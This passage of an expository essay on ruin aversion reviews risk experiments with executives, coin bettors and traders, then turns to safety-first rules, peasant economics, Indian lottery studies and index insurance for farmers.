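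In *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (2009), List and Mason used real stakes instead of hypothetical ones, but this meant removing the risk of ruin. They ran their experiment with 29 chief executives of coffee mills at the annual conference of Costa Rica's coffee institute, and repeated it with 101 students at the University of Costa Rica. To make the losses feel real, they first had everyone earn money in unrelated experiments, at least $100 for each executive and at least $10 for each student.

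Each person then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. The executives could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and the students a tenth as much. In one pair, an executive chose between a 5 per cent chance of losing $80 with a 35 per cent chance of losing $30, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $80 with a 49 per cent chance of losing $30. The average loss is $1 larger in the second gamble, so choosing it means paying to make the $80 loss less likely. At the end, a draw picked one of the 40 pairs, and everyone played the gamble they had chosen from it.

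Expected utility theory requires a gamble's appeal to change in proportion to the probabilities. List and Mason found that this didn't hold for either executives or students. When the $80 loss was unlikely, the executives tended to accept a little more risk of it than the students did, but they became more cautious as the extreme results became more likely.

List and Mason conclude that cost-benefit analysis substantially understates what people will pay to reduce small risks of large losses. Their examples support this only in part. Cutting the chance of the $80 loss from 10 to 5 per cent, and raising the chance of the $30 loss to match, saves $2.50 on average, but they estimate that the typical executive would pay only $1.70 for this. Cutting the chance of the $80 loss from 5 to 2.5 per cent in the same way saves $1.25, and they estimate that the executive would pay $1.35, more than the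 saving.

The executives therefore seem to value each percentage point more when the risk is already small, as prospect theory's decision weights would predict. But the estimates for students and executives match to a hundredth of a cent, even though the students faced losses a tenth as large. This suggests the estimates depend heavily on the formula List and Mason used to convert choices into dollar values.

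Whatever the right dollar figures are, the executives were not avoiding ruin. The worst result left them with at least $20 of the money they had just earned, and their companies were not involved. If they did give special weight to a small chance of the largest loss, that loss was trivial for a chief executive, which suggests a general tendency to overweight small probabilities rather than a fear of ruin.

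### Watching the target or the survival point

Real managers may not weigh probabilities the way either experiment assumes. March and Shapira (1987) reviewed studies of how executives think about risk and concluded in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, that their decisions depend heavily on which performance target has their attention, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

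This is a problem for the experiment with the $20 million loss. Laughhunn and colleagues calculated α from the exact probability at which a manager became indifferent, but a manager who pays little attention to probabilities has no such exact point. The opening choice, which offered even odds, is more trustworthy because it only shows whether a manager's α is above or below 1. The counts in the table are therefore better evidence than the values of α.

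March and Shapira developed the idea of shifting attention into a model in 1992. Managers in the model focus either on an aspiration level, the performance they hope to achieve, or on a survival point, where the firm fails. In a firm that is losing money and has a year's cash left, managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk as the shortfall grows, to close the gap, much as prospect theory predicts. With the same accounts, managers who focus on the survival point take less risk as the shortfall grows, because the firm is closer to failure.

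The model is a plausible explanation of how the 75 managers behaved. The researchers gave them a survival point by telling them which loss could bankrupt the firm. Some managers may have focused on that point while others focused on zero. But the model would explain the opposite result equally well unless someone can establish in advance what managers are focusing on.

In *Less Likely to Fail* (2006), Audia and Greve suggested that managers watch whichever is closer, their performance target or the point at which the firm would fail. A large firm can survive years of poor results, so its managers watch the target, while managers of a small firm, which is nearer to failure, watch the survival point. They tested the idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the stock exchange between 1974 and 1995. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships fluctuates widely, the equipment is specialised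 and hard to sell, and the firms had guaranteed their workers lifetime employment.

When performance fell further below the aspiration level, small firms expanded their shipyards less, while large firms either did not respond or expanded more. This is roughly what ruin aversion predicts, and it may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Audia and Greve found only six studies that detected an effect of performance below the aspiration level on firms' risk taking. Four showed more risk taking and two showed less, which the researchers who ran those two had not expected.

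Unlike the two experiments, the shipbuilding study covers real firms that could fail. But a small shipyard that is losing money may want to expand and lack the cash or credit to do so, since banks do not like to lend to struggling yards. It would then look cautious whatever its managers wanted. Size is also only a rough measure of how close a firm is to failure. The study follows 11 firms in one industry and excludes a dozen unlisted shipbuilders whose accounts Audia and Greve could not obtain.

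### Does prospect theory absorb ruin?

Prospect theory can be made to fit the managers who became cautious. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that, strictly, the value of a gain or loss depends on both its size and what the person already has. They compared a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the value curve for one level of wealth. For convenience, they used a single curve, because moderate differences in wealth hardly change people's preferences. The curve for a firm that goes under at a loss of $20 million could flatten up to that point and then fall steeply.

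Whether a loss is ruinous, however, depends on the firm's total wealth, which the single page leaves out. A $20 million loss would bankrupt a small firm but only reduce a large one's profit for the quarter. Prospect theory owes its success to the finding that people judge outcomes as gains and losses and largely ignore their total wealth. But a researcher has to look at total wealth to know where the curve should fall, so the theory has to borrow from expected utility on this point.

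Ruin could also affect choices through the decision weights. Kahneman and Tversky describe a version of Russian roulette, suggested by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a person must play but can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. Under expected utility theory, they should pay more to go from four to three. If money is worthless to the dead, a player facing four bullets should be willing to give up as much as a third of the value of living with their money intact to remove one, while a player facing one bullet should be willing to give up only a sixth.

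Prospect theory explains the common answer by the extra weight people give to certainty. This also explains choices that don't involve death, such as the preference of 78 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects for a certain week in England over an even chance of three weeks in England, France and Italy.

Prospect theory treats ruin more as an exception than as something it explains. The 1979 exception allows the usual pattern to stop, but it doesn't specify where it stops, how steeply the curve falls beyond that point, or why 20 of the 41 risk-seeking managers kept gambling. A researcher who draws the curve after seeing the choices can fit all of them, including those of the 27 managers who preferred an even chance of bankruptcy.

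A fairer test would set the ruin point in advance and vary it between groups. Researchers could offer two groups of managers the same $20 million gamble and tell only one group that the loss would close the firm. If prospect theory's formula is right, the groups should choose alike. If ruin matters in itself, the managers whose firm could fail should be more cautious, and the difference between the groups would measure how much of that caution is due to ruin rather than the size of the loss.

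## A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time: players who went bust anyway

Unlike the managers, who only imagined a $20 million loss, the players in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) could lose real money. They had a small balance and half an hour to bet it on a coin that favoured them. Victor Haghani had been a partner at Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998.

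The 61 players were mostly students of economics and finance, along with some young professionals. Each started with $25 and bet on a simulated coin, knowing that it had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. They could stake any part of their balance on either side, and had half an hour, enough for about 300 tosses. At the end they received a cheque for their balance, up to a maximum of $250, which they were told about only if a bet could take them to it. Anyone who went bust had to sit in the room until the time was up.

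Of the 61 players, 17 (28 per cent) went bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as finishing with less than $2. Another 13 (21 per cent) reached the maximum, counting anyone who finished with at least $200. The other 31 averaged $75, and the average payout to all players was $91. The coin landed heads on 59.6 per cent of 7,253 tosses, so bad luck does not explain these results.

### Staking a fifth, or everything

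For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1, or 20 per cent here. A Kelly bettor with $25 bets $5 on heads, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. Because the bettor always keeps four fifths of the balance, it cannot reach zero, except by rounding to the nearest cent, but it could still fall below $2.

The reciprocal of the balance gives a limit on how often that happens. A win divides the reciprocal by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8, so on average each toss multiplies it by

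0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1

and its expected value never changes. A fall from $25 to $2 makes the reciprocal 12.5 times as large. If more than 1 player in 12.5 fell that far and stopped there, the average reciprocal would end up above its starting value, which is impossible. So at most 8 per cent of Kelly bettors ever drop below $2, however long they play, and many of those recover. After 119 tosses, the number an average player made, about 1 per cent would have less than $2. After 300 tosses, the figure is about half that.

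A player who stakes everything on heads at every toss goes bust at the first tails. The chance of ruin is 40 per cent after one toss, 78 per cent after three, 92 per cent after five and 99.4 per cent after ten. Without a maximum payout, the average balance after ten tosses would still be $155, because one player in 165 would have $25,600. Four heads in a row are enough to reach the maximum payout, and the chance of that is 13 per cent.

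Haghani and Dewey simulated several constant stakes between these extremes.

| Share of balance staked on heads | Chance of reaching $250 |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 70% |
| 10% to 20% | About 95% |
| 40% | About 70% |
| Everything | 13% |
| What the 61 players did | 21% |

A player who stuck to any stake from 10 to 20 per cent of their money could expect just under $240. The players staked 15 per cent on average, but they swung between bets that were too small and bets so big that a few could wipe out the gains from a long run of sensible ones.

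### How the players lost

Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single toss at some point. Haghani and Dewey point out that this raised the chance of ruin from almost nothing to 40 per cent, or 60 per cent for those who bet on tails. I suspect many of these bets involved little money. A player can reach exactly zero only by staking the whole balance and losing, so the 18 must include everyone who finished with nothing, which may be nearly all of the 17 who went bust. If each of the 18 had made one such bet on heads, only about seven would have lost. Either some kept staking everything until they lost, or they had already lost most of their money and bet the last dollar or two because it hardly seemed worth keeping.

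Several players thought they should raise their bets after a loss. Someone who starts at $1 and doubles after every loss is $15 down after four tails in a row, and the remaining $10 is not enough for the next bet of $16. Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times, although every dollar staked on tails loses 20 cents on average. Of those who answered a question about the stated odds afterwards, 75 per cent said they believed them, though some players may have had doubts. The 13 players who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a string of heads, as if tails were due.

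Other players made small, fixed bets because they were afraid of going bust. Someone who always puts $1 on heads has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of ever losing the $25, by the gambler's ruin formula. But that player gains 20 cents a toss on average and finishes 300 tosses with about $85, some $155 less than a player who stakes a steady 10 to 20 per cent. These players avoided ruin, but they probably did not know they were giving up money to do so. Only five of the 61 had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those five still barely doubled their money or only broke even.

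### Twenty-five dollars is not a fortune

None of the theories predicts this behaviour well. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts that players who judge one toss at a time will refuse the bet at any stake, because a 60 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.47, a 40 per cent chance of a loss gets 0.39, and the loss counts 2.25 times as much. It still predicts refusal if players treat the $25 as a windfall, so that every outcome is a gain, because the weight on winning is below one half. The theory can explain the betting only if players judged the half hour as a whole.

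Expected utility theory recommends the Kelly stake to someone with logarithmic utility who owns nothing except the $25. That describes none of the players. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, a reply to Haghani and Dewey from a data specialist at Citibank, adds the player's other wealth to the calculation. If g is the balance in the game, w is the wealth outside it, and only one toss remains, the best stake as a share of the balance is

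(2p − 1) × (1 + w/g)

up to a limit of 1. With $25 in the game and $100 in the bank, the formula reaches 100 per cent. Someone with $100 to their name should therefore stake all $25 on the last toss, since losing it would reduce their fortune by only a fifth. When more tosses remain, going bust also costs the player the chance to make further good bets, so the best stake is smaller. A player with $25,000 outside the game and 25 tosses to go should begin by staking about 66 per cent.

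Viswanathan concludes that very large bets in such a game can be rational, but his calculation has no maximum payout, which makes a big difference. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* solves the game with its $250 limit for a player who wants only the highest average payout, whatever the risk. Starting with $25, this player stakes everything if there are three or fewer tosses left, but only $3 or $4 if there are 150. The average payout over 300 tosses is $246.61, so no more than about 1.4 per cent of such players can finish with nothing. The 61 players did not know the size of the limit in advance, which excuses some overbetting, but not the bets on tails and probably not 17 players going bust.

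Indifference to $25 doesn't explain the players' mistakes well, because someone who cared only about average winnings would have protected the balance for most of the half hour. The experiment is still weak evidence against the claim that people avoid ruin. The players had been given the money minutes earlier, and losing it didn't threaten their ability to pay rent. They couldn't recover within the game after going bust, but the loss had little effect on their lives, so the experiment mainly measured whether people know how to avoid ruin.

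This result is harder to explain for anyone who sees caution over small stakes as a habit left over from a time when small losses were dangerous. If that habit is strong enough to make a wealthy bank client refuse to risk $500 to win $550, it should have some effect on a student who starts with $25 and can see the balance falling towards zero. It did affect the players who made small, fixed bets, but 18 others staked everything.

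### Tomorrow's newspaper

The 2016 paper quotes Taleb's remark that an investor who received the news 24 hours in advance would go bust in less than a year. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a later test of a version of this claim by Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth. In November 2023, 118 young adults with financial training received $50 each and saw the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day ahead for 15 dates between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. They could bet on American shares and on government bonds, with positions of up to 50 times their capital in each. At 50 times, a 2 per cent move the wrong way wipes out the balance. The most anyone could take home was $100.

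The average payout was $51.62, and 16 per cent of players went bust. Players guessed the direction of the market correctly only 51.5 per cent of the time, so their edge was much smaller than the coin bettors'. But those who went bust did so because their bets were too big. Players took positions of more than 20 times their capital on about 30 per cent of trading days. Elm Wealth calculates that nobody would have gone bust if players had made the same guesses with steady positions of six times capital in shares and eight times in bonds.

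Five senior traders who played the same game all made money and, on average, more than doubled their stake. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Professional experience may well teach people to avoid ruin, but these five had survived in a business that removes people who go bust, and the firm had picked them for their success.

Of roughly 1,500 people who had played on the firm's website by 2024, without money at stake, 36 per cent went bust, more than twice the rate among the paid players. People may take more care when the money is real, even if it is only $50. The comparison is loose, though, because the online players were not selected finance students and could play as often as they liked. According to The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket*, the number of online players has since passed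 60,000, and they have done substantially worse than the paid group. For the latest version, the firm also had four AI models play ten games each as a middle-aged investor with their entire financial wealth at stake. Claude and ChatGPT made money on average, while Grok and Gemini lost it. The models' average positions ranged from seven to 12 times capital, and the firm judged that all four risked a catastrophic loss.

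### Surviving at a cost

In the coin game, a player must survive to win a large payout, so caution and profit mostly go together. Oprea (2014) designed a game in which they conflict, described in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*. Each player had an account whose cash moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, slightly more often up than down. The player set a ceiling and kept any cash above it as earnings. If the cash ran out, the account went bankrupt and stayed at zero for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. Players went through dozens of periods, each starting with fresh cash.

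A high ceiling keeps more cash in the account, which postpones bankruptcy but means that more is lost when it comes. In one version of the game, the most profitable ceiling also gave a good chance of survival, and players moved decisively towards it. In the other, the most profitable ceiling was only 7 points, which left the account exposed to bankruptcy. Players of that version persistently set their ceilings too high and earned less than they could have. Changing the feedback, the odds and the wording did not stop this.

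Risk aversion does not explain the players' caution. Holding more cash made earnings more variable, so a player who disliked risk would have set a lower ceiling than the most profitable one. Oprea shows in a supplement that an extremely risk-averse player would have set it at zero, taken the starting cash and gone bankrupt at once. Loss aversion does not fit well either, because bankruptcy took away nothing that the player had already withdrawn. Oprea concludes that people are biased towards survival, but allows that this bias could be related to loss aversion if they felt the loss of future earnings.

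This is better evidence of ruin aversion in the strict sense than anything in the coin game, because players gave bankruptcy more weight than its cost in money could justify. But it isn't evidence that they were right to do so. Taleb's argument about losses that nobody recovers from does not apply here, because bankruptcy lasted only minutes and players started afresh in the next period.

Players in Oprea's game carefully protected a temporary account, while a quarter of the coin bettors went bust. One likely reason for the difference is that survival in Oprea's game depended on a single control, and players saw its effects dozens of times. The coin bettors had to work out for themselves which stakes would ruin them, and most had only one attempt.

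Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, come close to comparing the same gambles with and without a point of no return. Their 22 participants chose between places to forage for up to three imaginary days. In one case, a forager starts with 2 energy points, uses up 1 a day, and has a 40 per cent chance each day of finding 3. The forager has a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing on the first two days, which means starvation and ends the trial with no prize. In the other half of the experiment, participants chose between casino wheels with the same final prizes and the same odds. The wheel matching this case paid nothing 36 per cent of the time, 2 points 29 per cent of the time, 5 points 29 per cent of the time, and 8 points 6 per cent of the time.

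Because the payoffs were identical, a theory based only on final outcomes predicts the same choices in both halves. The best account of the choices combined the average prize with the chance of getting nothing, and most participants gave that chance more weight when it meant starvation. Part of the effect could come from practice, since everyone saw the casino wheels first, or from the foraging choices requiring people to combine several days' odds in their heads. Participants never saw the results of their choices, including whether they had starved.

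Korn and Bach's formula fits expected utility theory quite easily, although they present their result as a challenge to economic models that look only at final outcomes. Subtracting a fixed amount for each percentage point of the chance of getting nothing is the same as giving each prize its face value and giving zero a penalty. The theory cannot explain why the penalty grows when the same zero is called starvation. The penalty was finite in both halves of the experiment, so a large enough average prize could make up for a higher chance of starving.

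## Subsistence farmers and the rule of safety first

A farming family that eats what it grows can go hungry after a bad harvest, which nobody did in Korn and Bach's foraging game, so its choice of crop is a more serious test of ruin aversion. Suppose the family needs 80 sacks of grain a year. A traditional variety yields 100 sacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A new variety averages 130, with a standard deviation of 40. A family that wanted the highest average yield would plant the new variety, but its harvest would fall below 80 sacks more often, and a good harvest the next year can't help a family that has already starved.

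### Roy's rule

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule for investors, which was to choose the option with the lowest chance of falling below a disaster level. Investors, like farmers, seldom know the exact odds of a very bad result, so Roy assumed that they know only the average and the standard deviation. He used Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance of a result at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k², whatever the distribution.

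Call the average m, the standard deviation s and the disaster level d, with d below m. A harvest of d or less is at least (m − d)/s standard deviations from the average, so

chance of d or less ≤ s² / (m − d)²

Roy's investor makes this upper limit as small as possible by choosing the option with the highest score:

(m − d) / s

The traditional variety scores (100 − 80)/10 = 2.0, and the new one scores (130 − 80)/40 = 1.25. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of hunger to at most 25 per cent for the traditional variety and 64 per cent for the new one. If harvests follow a bell curve, the actual chances are much lower, about 2 and 11 per cent, but the traditional variety is still safer. The family plants it and gives up 30 sacks a year on average.

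Which variety scores higher depends on how much the family needs. The two tie at 90 sacks, and above that the new one scores higher because the traditional one no longer leaves much margin.

Farmers can also divide their land between the two crops. If the harvests vary independently, planting about 14 per cent of the land with the new variety raises the score to 2.36 and cuts the chance of hunger from about 2 to 1 per cent. It also raises the average harvest to 104. Droughts that hit both crops weaken the protection against hunger, which disappears if the correlation between the harvests reaches about 0.6. The safety-first rule can therefore lead a cautious farmer to plant a little of a risky crop.

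### Safety first and expected utility

Roy's rule is in one sense a special case of expected utility theory. If every harvest below 80 has a utility of 0 and every harvest of 80 or more has a utility of 1, expected utility is the chance of having enough, so maximising it minimises the chance of disaster. The score gives the same ranking when harvests follow a bell curve.

This utility function obeys the continuity axiom, which Taleb's ban on ruin violates. Even so, a person with this function will never accept a higher risk of disaster for a bigger prize, because once they have enough to eat, nothing more is worth anything to them. A crop that averaged 1,000 sacks with a standard deviation of 500 would score 1.84 and lose to the traditional variety. If harvests follow a bell curve, the family would be refusing an average harvest ten times as large to avoid one extra percentage point of risk.

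The size of a shortfall makes no difference either. A family that follows the rule would rather run a 2 per cent chance of harvesting nothing than a 3 per cent chance of being one sack short. That makes sense if being one sack short means death, but most families could borrow a sack or eat a little less.

The score can also mislead when harvests do not follow a bell curve. Suppose the traditional variety yields either 90 or 110 sacks, with equal chance, and the new one yields either 90 or 170. The averages and standard deviations are the same as before, so the traditional variety still scores higher, 2.0 against 1.25. But neither variety ever falls below 80 sacks, and the new one has the same worst harvest and a much larger best one, so anyone who prefers more grain to less should plant it.

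A less extreme rule limits the risk of disaster and lets the farmer pursue profit within that limit. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, recommends a version of this rule, called "lexicographic safety first", over expected utility, which he thinks is an unrealistic account of how farmers decide. If the harvests are independent, a family that tolerates a 5 per cent chance of hunger could plant just over half its land with the new variety and expect 116 sacks. This family behaves much more like an ordinary risk-averse investor than like someone who refuses any risk of ruin, whatever the benefit.

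### Scott, Popkin and the village

The political scientist James Scott based his theory of peasant politics on the fear of a bad harvest. According to a New York Review of Books review of the debate, he compared the peasant to a man standing permanently up to his neck in water, whom a ripple could drown. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), Scott argued that people in this position reasonably put security before profit and developed a shared morality that reflected this priority.

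*Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009) sets out the two principles Scott identified. Villagers owe each other help, such as shared labour and gifts to relatives in trouble, and everyone has a right to subsistence. Landlords and the state may take part of the harvest, but not the part a family needs to live. Scott used this to explain the peasant rebellions of the 1930s in Southeast Asia. He thought the violation of this right made people angry, and that poverty alone would not have been enough.

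Suppose a tenant needs 80 sacks a year and is equally likely to harvest 180 sacks or 100. A landlord who takes a fifth of the crop collects 28 sacks a year on average and always leaves the tenant at least 80. A fixed rent of 25 sacks takes less on average but leaves the tenant only 75 in a bad year. On Scott's account, the tenant will resent the fixed rent more. *Moral Economy in Its Place* describes subsistence as a threshold at which people's judgements of whether power is legitimate could be expected to change sharply, much as an absorbing barrier changes the meaning of a loss.

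Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that Scott had made the old village sound kinder than it was. He called romantic portraits of village life "greatly overdrawn," in a passage Cochrane quotes in *The Rational Peasant (1979) Popkin*. Popkin argued that village welfare worked badly, that patrons could be brutal, and that peasants often preferred markets when they had the chance, citing the rush for land in Cochinchina, in southern Vietnam, after the French made it habitable. Better trade and communications also kept people alive when a local harvest failed. Popkin accepted that peasants are averse to risk, but he thought they still invested and gambled when they had something to spare.

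Both men therefore believed that peasants feared falling below subsistence, but they disagreed about who protected peasants from it and how peasants behaved when they were above it. Historical cases can't easily settle the second disagreement, because a farmer who refuses a new crop may be afraid of hunger or may lack credit. Rebellion is also hard to reconcile with ruin aversion. Scott wrote that indignation prompted the rebels "to risk everything," which an absolute rule against risking ruin would forbid unless obedience also meant ruin.

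### Inferring caution from the fields

Moscardi and de Janvry (1977), in *Attitudes Toward Risk Among Peasants*, tried to measure this fear from survey data on farmers in Puebla, Mexico. They assumed that the farmers followed a safety-first rule, worked out how cautious each farmer must have been to make the choices they did, and then related that caution to the household's circumstances. The approach has the advantage of using real choices. But if a farmer buys less fertiliser than would pay best, the method counts the gap as caution, even if the farmer could not get a loan. And because Moscardi and de Janvry assumed safety first, they could not test whether farmers follow it.

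The economist Hans Binswanger first tried interviews in India, modelled on a study of 103 farmers in Brazil by John Dillon and Pasquale Scandizzo, before deciding to use lotteries. The interviewers asked farmers to compare a certain income with one that was good in three years out of four. In one version the bad year left the family below subsistence, and in the other it did not. This is close to a direct test of ruin aversion, and the Brazilian results support the idea. When subsistence was at risk, 84 per cent of farmers gave clearly risk-averse answers, against 64 per cent when it was safe.

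The Indian figures were almost the same, at 79 and 77 per cent. However, in the Indian version with subsistence at risk, the uncertain income averaged only half of what the family needed, so the family had little safety to protect. The interviews were also unreliable. In one village, one interviewer classed 20 of 33 people as extremely risk averse, while a colleague who questioned the same people classed only 10 that way.

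### Lotteries in six Indian villages

For *Attitudes toward Risk*, Binswanger (1980) ran lotteries for 240 households in some of the poorer regions of India. Each person chose one option from a list, and a coin toss decided the payment. Many could not read, so he gave them photographs of the options with the sums laid out in coins. They had days to think and to consult their families. The stakes rose a hundredfold over several weeks. At the highest stakes he paid, the riskiest options were worth 100 rupees on average, more than an unskilled labourer earned in a month. Finally, he asked people to imagine stakes ten times higher.

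The table gives the payments at the Rs 50 level and the share of people who chose each option in the three villages that played every level.

| Payment on heads or tails (rupees) | Average | Chose it at 1/100 of these stakes | Chose it at these stakes | Chose it at 10 times these stakes (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 50 | 50 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 45 or 95 | 70 | 5.9% | 5.1% | 13.6% |
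| 40 or 120 | 80 | 28.5% | 34.8% | 51.7% |
| 30 or 150 | 90 | 20.2% | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| 10 or 190 | 100 | 15.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| 0 or 200 | 100 | 18.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Options with extra risk and no higher average | 80 or 90 | 10.1% | 9.3% | 2.5% |

People became more cautious as the stakes rose, but very few took the sure payment. This is a problem for safety first, at least if people apply the rule to the lottery alone. Binswanger (1981), in *Attitudes Toward Risk*, tested several versions of the rule. A person who wants the best worst case should take the sure 50 rupees, but at most 2.5 per cent did. Roy's score is also highest for the sure payment at any disaster level below 50 rupees, because a sure payment has a standard deviation of zero.

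Binswanger also considered whether people want the best chance of reaching some target sum. This would explain why so few people chose the two safest options at the lowest stakes only if most targets lay between half a rupee and two rupees. But at the Rs 50 level, every option except the riskiest is certain to beat such a target. People should then have had no preference among those options, and about 28 per cent should have chosen the two safest, but fewer than 8 per cent did.

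A defender of safety first can answer, as Binswanger accepted, that whether a family has enough food depends on its income for the whole year, not on one coin toss. If people add the lottery to the rest of their income, his tests don't rule out two versions of the rule, but only because those versions predict nothing unless the researcher also knows each family's target and the odds of each possible harvest. The lexicographic version fails even on this assumption. Higher stakes improve a family's safety whichever option it chooses, so people should have moved towards riskier options with higher average payoffs as the stakes rose, but they moved towards safer ones.

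Ruin explains the farmers' caution less well once the harvest is counted, for the same reason as in Samuelson's coin toss. Suppose each extra rupee cuts a family's chance of hunger by the same proportion. A family that cares only about avoiding hunger should then choose the gamble paying 10 or 190 rupees over every other option, unless an extra 150 rupees would at least halve that chance. When the stakes were a tenth as large, the corresponding sum was 15 rupees, roughly a labourer's weekly wage, yet about 80 per cent of people still chose an option with a lower average payoff.

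The farmers seem to have judged the lotteries separately from the wealth they already had, as prospect theory assumes. Raising the winnings by less than 100 rupees changed their caution as much as raising their wealth by more than 10,000 rupees would have. Richer farmers were only slightly less cautious than poorer ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The worst result of any lottery was to win nothing, because Binswanger did not think it right to let poor people gamble away their own money. We therefore learn little from the experiment about what farmers do when they could lose the family's food. It does show that poor farmers are moderately risk averse even when they can't be ruined, so the risk of ruin can't fully explain their caution.

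### Insurance that few farmers buy

Insurance reduces the risk of a ruinous harvest, so a farmer who follows Roy's rule should value it highly. Suppose a policy halves the standard deviation of the new variety, from 40 to 20. If the premium is actuarially fair, meaning equal to the average payout, the farmer still averages 130 sacks and the score doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. The farmer could lose an average of up to 10 sacks a year on the policy before the traditional variety, which scores 2.0, became the better choice.

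Expected utility theory also implies that anyone who is risk averse will choose fair insurance over none. Prospect theory's prediction is less clear. With the 1992 parameters, someone who sees the premium as a sure loss will insure against a disaster that comes one year in ten, but is almost exactly indifferent to insuring against one that comes one year in four.

Researchers have mostly tested index insurance, which pays out when a measure such as rainfall at a weather station crosses a set level, so nobody has to inspect the fields. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reviewed 20 of them in *Leveraging index insurance to protect farmers from weather-based risk* (2024) and found very little demand. In the six studies that varied the price, typically fewer than 10 per cent of farmers, and never more than 20 per cent, bought cover at market prices.

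Market prices for insurance usually include the insurer's costs, which makes it hard to judge demand from them alone. In *See It Grow*, Kramer, Cecchi and colleagues (2025) offered farmers in Kenya rainfall insurance at an actuarially fair price, during one of the country's worst droughts in 40 years. Only 13 per cent bought it.

One explanation is basis risk, the mismatch between the index and a farmer's own losses. Suppose a family needs 80 sacks and harvests 85 in a bad year. If it pays a premium worth 10 sacks and its field dries out while rain falls at the weather station, it gets no payout and is left with 75. The insurance has caused the shortfall it was meant to prevent, so a strictly safety-first farmer may be right to refuse it.

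Kramer and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 191 villages to different offers. Some farmers received free rainfall cover for three seasons, and about 20 per cent of them then bought it at a discount. Others received a policy that judged damage from smartphone photographs of their own crops. Of these, 29 per cent bought cover at a 20 per cent discount and 35 per cent at an 80 per cent discount. The photographs made farmers more likely to trust the insurer, and they helped most in the dry counties, where the weather is most dangerous, as ruin aversion would predict.

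Cash is another obstacle, because premiums usually fall due before planting, when families have least to spare. In a Kenyan contract-farming scheme that J-PAL describes, 72 per cent of farmers bought insurance when they could pay at harvest, against 5 per cent when they had to pay in advance. The effect was largest for poorer farmers. A family close to ruin may refuse a premium out of the same fear that insurance is meant to relieve. But paying at harvest also protects farmers against an insurer that fails to pay, so the result may partly reflect distrust of insurers. A similar offer in Ethiopia raised take-up by less, from 8 to 24 per cent.

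Some farmers may already have protection of the kind Scott described. An eight-year study of rainfall insurance in Gujarat, India, published by 3ie (2019), found that payouts often replaced help from other people and had no measurable effect on what families consumed or saved.

These explanations account for much of the low demand, but they do not remove the difficulty. The photograph policy reduced basis risk, farmers had already tried it free, and with the larger discount it cost about 40 shillings in a season when a bag of fertiliser could cost 7,500. Almost two thirds still refused it. Anyone who would pay any amount to avoid ruin should pay 40 shillings for even a modest chance that the insurer will honour the policy.

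### Farming with a floor

Farmers take more risks when they are insured, which suggests that fear of a bad season holds uninsured farmers back. In Andhra Pradesh, India, researchers gave some farmers rainfall insurance and others a cash grant of similar value. Of the farmers who received cash, 45 per cent planted weather-sensitive cash crops. The share was 6 percentage points higher among the insured, so the extra money alone can't explain the difference. *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, by Karlan, Osei and colleagues, also compared cash with insurance, in northern Ghana, and concluded that uninsured risk was what limited investment. Unlike most other studies, it found strong demand for insurance.

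Castaing and Gazeaud (2025), in *Do Index Insurance Programs Live Up to Their Promises?*, pooled eight experiments in Africa and South Asia. On average, offering insurance led farmers to cultivate 8 per cent more land and spend 16 per cent more on seeds, 9 per cent more on pesticides and 8 per cent more on fertiliser, according to their World Bank summary, *Does index insurance really work for smallholder farmers?* The results varied so much between places that Castaing and Gazeaud estimated a 25 per cent chance of a negative effect on fertiliser spending in a new setting. An earlier version of the paper, Castaing and Gazeaud (2022), covering six of the experiments, found no clear change in how risky the farmers' mix of crops was.

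In the Kenyan trial, 67 per cent of farmers used fertiliser in the villages without free cover, compared with 76 per cent in the villages given rainfall insurance and 77 per cent in those given insurance based on photographs. Insurance for that season can't explain all of the 9-point increase in the rainfall villages, because insurance purchases there rose by only 7 percentage points. The earlier free seasons and their payouts may have contributed.

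Ordinary risk aversion would also make insured farmers invest more. If ruin matters in itself, the increase should occur mainly among families close to ruin. Castaing and Gazeaud's 2022 version found somewhat larger effects among poorer households, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no difference.

A trial in Bangladesh comes closer to isolating the effect of a floor under income. A trusted charity told farming households in flood-prone areas that they were guaranteed a loan if a flood came. Those who received regular reminders of the guarantee rented 27 per cent more land for farming and used more pesticide, though few of them ever took the loan.

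## Foraging birds and other choosers near a survival line

Roy's safety-first rule favours a steady crop only if that crop normally yields enough. Suppose two crops both average 100 sacks a year, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with 40. If harvests follow a bell curve, a family that needs 120 sacks has enough in only 2 per cent of years with the steady crop, but in 31 per cent with the variable one. Because the rule minimises the chance of falling short, it favours the variable crop for this family and the steady crop for a family that needs 80 sacks.

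A small bird in winter faces this choice every day. It can't feed at night, so it must go to roost with enough energy to last until morning.

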